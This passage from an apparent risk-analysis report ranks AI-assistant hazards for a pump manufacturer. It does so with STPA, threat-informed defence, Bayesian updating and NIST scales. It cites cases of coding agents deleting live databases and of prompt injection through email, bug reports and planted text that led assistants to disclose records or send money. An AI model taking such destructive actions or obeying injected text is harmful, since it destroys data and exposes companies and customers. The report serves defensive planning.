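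STPA also depends on an accurate model of the system. Jason Lemkin thought that Replit kept development and live data apart, and Jer Crane did not know that PocketOS's token could delete storage volumes. An analysis based on their understanding could easily have missed the hazard. The *STPA Handbook* recommends writing down such assumptions and the events that should prompt someone to check them again. For Dunmore, a new version of the coding agent would be one such event. Other companies' accidents also suggest which assumptions to check.

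### Threat-informed defence

Threat-informed defence sets priorities by "what has happened rather than what could happen", according to *What is Threat-Informed Defense?* from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The centre argues that limited security budgets should go towards defences against common attack methods, because these defences stay useful for longer and work against many attackers. An attacker can replace an internet address in minutes, so blocking one achieves little, but changing a whole method of attack takes much more time and money.

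The largest documented losses support this approach. The thieves in the Drift, Klue and Nx cases used conventional methods, which is consistent with earlier studies, cited by Pustozerova and colleagues, that found attackers prefer cheap, reliable attacks. A company with one week for security work could reasonably start with its access tokens and software packages.

Threat-informed defence has much less evidence to draw on for attacks specific to agents. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, announced that the team had found the "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". That claim was based on four cases, all of them researchers' exercises, so by the centre's own standard they are evidence only of what could happen.

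MITRE also collects reports of attackers' techniques from organisations that volunteer them. *CTID Roadmap 2024* (Sundar, 2024) describes combining these "sightings" to find the most common techniques. The combined reports are better evidence than four exercises, but they depend on which organisations contribute and what their security tools can detect. For example, a company that keeps no record of what its assistant reads cannot report a prompt injection.

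A defender of the method could accept all this and still put conventional attacks first, because they account for most of the known theft. That is a sound starting point, but attackers' preferences can change quickly, for at least three reasons:

- Better defences can change the attackers' choice. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense itself writes that attackers keep using proven methods while they work and hold new ones back until defences improve. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US standards agency, calls this kind of response "threat shifting". If vendors make stolen tokens useless, manipulating the assistant becomes more attractive.
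- The cost of an attack can fall as soon as someone publishes it. EchoLeak took specialists about three months to develop. Whoever attacked Cline may simply have copied a working technique from a researcher's public test project.
- The finding comes from older studies of attacks carefully optimised against a particular model, which can cost much more than an injection in plain English.

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend defending against the rarer attacks now, because their impact could be high and an agent's powers could increase it. Attackers' current preference for stolen tokens is a good reason to deal with those first, but it doesn't justify leaving prompt injection off the list.

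### Updating probabilities on incidents

Managers have to compare AI hazards with fire, fraud and other risks that compete for the same budget. A NIST supplement to its report on cyber security and enterprise risk recommends recording the likelihood and impact of threats in a risk register, so that an organisation can prioritise among them. If the basis for an estimate is stated, managers can also correct it when new evidence appears.

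An example in the *STPA Handbook* shows why that matters, although the handbook uses it to make a different point. A manufacturer calculated that cells in its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Suppose both malfunctions involved venting and the aircraft had flown 100,000 hours in total by then. If the calculation had been right, the chance of at least two ventings would have been about 1 in 20,000, so anyone who updated the estimate would have stopped believing the original figure.

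The same reasoning applies to losses through AI assistants. Let one company-year mean one company using a product for one year. Suppose an analyst's initial estimate carries as much weight as having seen *a* losses in *b* company-years. The record then covers *T* further company-years and contains *k* known losses, and a share *d* of all losses becomes known. If losses occur independently at a steady rate, a standard Bayesian calculation gives the new estimate:

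yearly chance of a loss ≈ (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *dT*)

An analyst who starts at 1 per cent a year, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 100, would reach these estimates after 1,000 company-years:

| Share of losses that become known | No known losses | Two known losses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.09% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 0.91% | 2.7% |

If every loss becomes known, finding none reduces the estimate to about one-eleventh of its starting value. Even finding two reduces it, because 2 in 1,000 is lower than the analyst expected. If only one loss in a hundred becomes known, finding none barely changes the estimate, but finding two nearly triples it. So when most losses stay hidden, finding a loss changes the estimate much more than finding none.

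Nobody has good values for *T* or *d*. A registry's percentages can't substitute for them, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading theirs as the risk of deploying an agent.

Accidents pose a similar problem. Dunmore might expect an accident every two months or every 17 years, depending on how often its coding agent encounters a hazard. On NIST's frequency scale, the first rate is "moderate" (1 to 10 times a year) and the second is "very low" (less than once in 10 years). People who reasonably disagree about this one input can therefore rate the same hazard two levels apart.

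The *STPA Handbook* also objects that people are less likely to challenge a number than a judgement in words, even when the number is a guess. NIST claims less for its own method than many users of risk registers do. In its guide, "likelihood" is a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, not a statistical quantity.

Quantitative analysis is still worth doing where a company can collect its own data. Dunmore could count the tasks its coding agent performs, the commands a safeguard blocks and the approval requests developers refuse. After a few months, it would know far more about accidents in its own systems than it could learn from any public registry. It would learn much less about thefts from the same records, because it might not notice a successful one.

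### The NIST relevance scale

NIST also provides a simpler scale, which grades a threat by who has seen or described it. It requires no rates. The first two columns below give NIST's five values and their meanings, and the third suggests what evidence about AI assistants would fit each one:

| Value | What it means | Evidence that would fit for Dunmore |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The organisation has seen the event or technique | A realized loss or a near miss at Dunmore |
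| Expected | Its peers or partners have seen it | A realized loss or a near miss at one of its dealers or at another pump manufacturer |
| Anticipated | A trusted source has reported it | A realized loss elsewhere, such as the Drift theft, or a near miss elsewhere, such as the failed attack through Amazon Q |
| Predicted | A trusted source has predicted it | A demonstrated attack such as EchoLeak, or a careful laboratory result |
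| Possible | A somewhat credible source has described it | A laboratory result published with too little detail to check |

A realized loss and a near miss have the same value because the scale measures how close to the organization the event was observed, regardless of the damage. This is sensible for finding hazards, because a company can learn from the failed attack through Amazon Q even though no customer lost data.

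"Predicted" is the better value for a demonstrated attack like EchoLeak because Dunmore wants to know what attackers do, and nobody has reported an attacker using it. "Anticipated" would also be defensible, since trusted sources reported that EchoLeak worked. A good laboratory result would get the same value as EchoLeak, although an attack on a product with its protections running is stronger evidence, so Dunmore should record the type of evidence beside the value.

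The scale becomes risky when a company uses it to shorten its list. NIST lets each organisation decide which values to take seriously, and events the organisation judges irrelevant get no further consideration. An organisation that tolerates more risk may require stronger evidence. If Dunmore considered only "confirmed" and "expected" events, it would discard the Drift theft unless a dealer, supplier or similar firm had been a victim. It would also discard nearly everything else in the public record, because pump manufacturers seldom publish accounts of their security failures.

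NIST has a sixth value, "N/A", for an event that does not currently apply. Microsoft has fixed the flaw that EchoLeak exploited, so that exact attack is now N/A. The broader event, in which a stranger's text makes an assistant disclose records, still applies to any company whose assistant reads email from outside the company. Dunmore should use N/A only for the exact attack, because otherwise each fix would appear to remove the whole hazard.

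### A rule for using incidents

STPA supplies the initial list of hazards, and attackers' behaviour and incident data then help to rank it. The three methods can work together if analysts add hazards or raise their rank in response to incidents, but never remove a hazard because it is absent from the incident record.

The rule would have helped in the Drift case. Before August 2025, a company that listed only known losses through AI chatbots might well have left out the theft of connection tokens, but asking what its chatbot could read would have given it a reason to include them.

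A case in the *STPA Handbook* shows how the other half of the rule would apply. In the 1970s, a chemical company determined that a catalyst was inert and could not contribute to an accident. The catalyst's composition and manufacture later changed, and it was involved in two explosions at the company's plants. The engineers who designed a new plant still treated it as inert, and that plant later had a serious accident too. Under the rule, the first explosion would have put the catalyst back on the list of hazards, and the second would have raised its rank.

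The list can shrink, but only when the system changes. If Dunmore revokes its coding agent's database credentials and confirms that the agent cannot obtain others, the hazard is gone and Dunmore can cross it off. NIST allows assessors to move threats that match no known weakness in the organisation to the end of the table, spend no more time on them in the current assessment and look at them again in the next one.

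The rule could also make a company overreact to headlines, since dramatic stories raise a hazard's rank and the hazard stays on the list even after months without incidents. Dunmore can limit this by checking whether a source documented a loss in each story and whether Dunmore has the kind of access that made the loss possible. The deletion of PocketOS's database passes both tests. The payment that Grok relayed passes the first, but Dunmore has no cryptocurrency wallet and would need to look at how its own payments work.

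A lack of reported losses is sometimes evidence that a hazard is rare. If office assistants often wiped whole shared drives, many companies would notice and some would complain in public. The lack of such complaints is fair evidence that this rarely happens, so Dunmore can lower the hazard's rank. It can do the same for other unreported losses that would be obvious and involve widely used products. The lack of known thefts through assistants is much weaker evidence, because the victim may notice nothing unusual.

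Any ranking of hazards goes out of date. NIST notes that some assessments are valid only until a product's next release. Vendors of AI agents release new versions often, and a new version may add a tool or change which actions need approval.

### Ranking Dunmore's hazards

The following table applies the rule to seven hazards at Dunmore, under three assumptions about the firm. Dunmore plans to add a website chatbot with a token that can read every service record. It has tested a backup that the coding agent cannot delete, and restored the order database within a day. Its bank requires a second employee to approve each new payee on a separate device.

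The count for routine deletions comes from the ROGUE-AI catalogue, which lists 32 harmful incidents involving lost data. Only 10 of the catalogue's harmful incidents involved an attacker, so at least 22 of the 32 did not. The other counts cover documented cases, with one entry per event or campaign. Cline appears twice because a malicious bug report apparently exposed the company, and an altered release then reached its users.

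| Hazard at Dunmore | Best evidence and NIST value | Possible loss | Known losses | Rank by count | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's token can read every service record | Realized: Drift, Context.ai and Klue (anticipated) | Customers' service records disclosed | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The coding agent installs outside packages on computers that hold database credentials | Realized: Nx, postmark-mcp, Cline and TrojanPony (anticipated) | Orders and source code copied, or the database wiped | 4 | 2 | 2 |
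| The coding agent can delete live orders during routine work | Realized: Replit, DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and others (anticipated) | Dealers cannot order until Dunmore restores the database | At least 22 | 1 | 3 |
| The office assistant reads strangers' email alongside contracts and service records | Demonstrated: EchoLeak and later attacks on Copilot (predicted) | Prices and customers' records disclosed | 0 | 6= | 4 |
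| The coding agent reads dealers' bug reports while holding database credentials | Realized, though the first step is circumstantial: Cline (anticipated) | Orders copied, altered or wiped | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The office assistant can alter service records while reading outside text | Demonstrated: unauthorised changes in other products (predicted) | Wrong maintenance information reaches a customer | 0 | 6= | 6 |
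| The office assistant can use the bank's website while reading outside text | Realized in cryptocurrency: Grok and Lobstar Wilde (anticipated) | Money sent to a stranger | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The counts are crude because they come from different collections and not all of the 22 deletions involved a database. Two more cases could reverse the order of the chatbot and the outside packages. The adjusted ranks are judgements about how likely each loss is at Dunmore and how much of it the firm could undo. Another analyst might reasonably swap neighbouring rows.

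The planned chatbot rises from third to first because a count of events treats the Drift theft as one loss, although it affected hundreds of organisations. Dunmore also can't reverse a disclosure by restoring a backup, and its customers, including water companies, would bear part of the harm. Vendors may be slow to notice such thefts, as Context.ai was.

Routine deletion falls from first to third. Deletions are easier to notice than thefts, so the count probably overstates how much more common they are. Dunmore's tested backup also limits the likely damage to about a day's disruption and the loss of any orders placed since the last copy. The hazard still ranks fairly high because it can happen without an attacker and the developers use the agent every working day.

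The assistant that reads strangers' email rises from joint sixth to fourth, even though it has no known victims. Dividing that count by any rate to correct for hidden losses would still give zero. The assistant moves up because researchers have repeatedly succeeded in attacking a similar product, a victim would probably see only a normal answer, and Dunmore is itself exposed. Dunmore's office staff receive email from strangers all day and use the assistant on the same mailboxes that hold its contracts.

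The bank's website falls from fourth to last because a second employee must approve payments. A lack of incidents involving ordinary bank accounts would not have justified the change on its own. Both known losses came from cryptocurrency wallets that could send money without an effective check. Dunmore's check could still fail if the second employee confirms a supplier's bank details by asking the same assistant.

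Outside packages stay second because criminals already use them for attacks on a large scale and the developers' computers hold a valuable password. The bug-report hazard stays fifth, partly because only dealers can file reports, so a stranger would first need a dealer's account. Altered service records have no known losses, so a list based on incidents alone would omit them. They stay on this list because a wrong entry could lead a customer to skip maintenance on a pump, and the mistake might go unnoticed until the pump failed.

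Dunmore should consider how easily each hazard can be reduced, as well as its rank, when deciding what to fix first. Revoking the coding agent's database credentials would remove two of the seven hazards and greatly reduce the damage that a malicious package could do. This is a strong control in Leveson's terms and might take an afternoon. Limiting the chatbot's token to adding new enquiries is also easy if Dunmore does it before launch. The office assistant is harder to secure because it has to read outside email. Dunmore could stop it from displaying outside images and links and deny it access to the most sensitive contracts, but some risk would remain.

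The ranking depends heavily on the three assumed facts. If the next test of the backup failed, routine deletion would rank first again until Dunmore fixed the backup or revoked the credentials. If the bank stopped requiring a second approval, the assistant's access to the bank's website would rank near the top. A public registry would not show either change.
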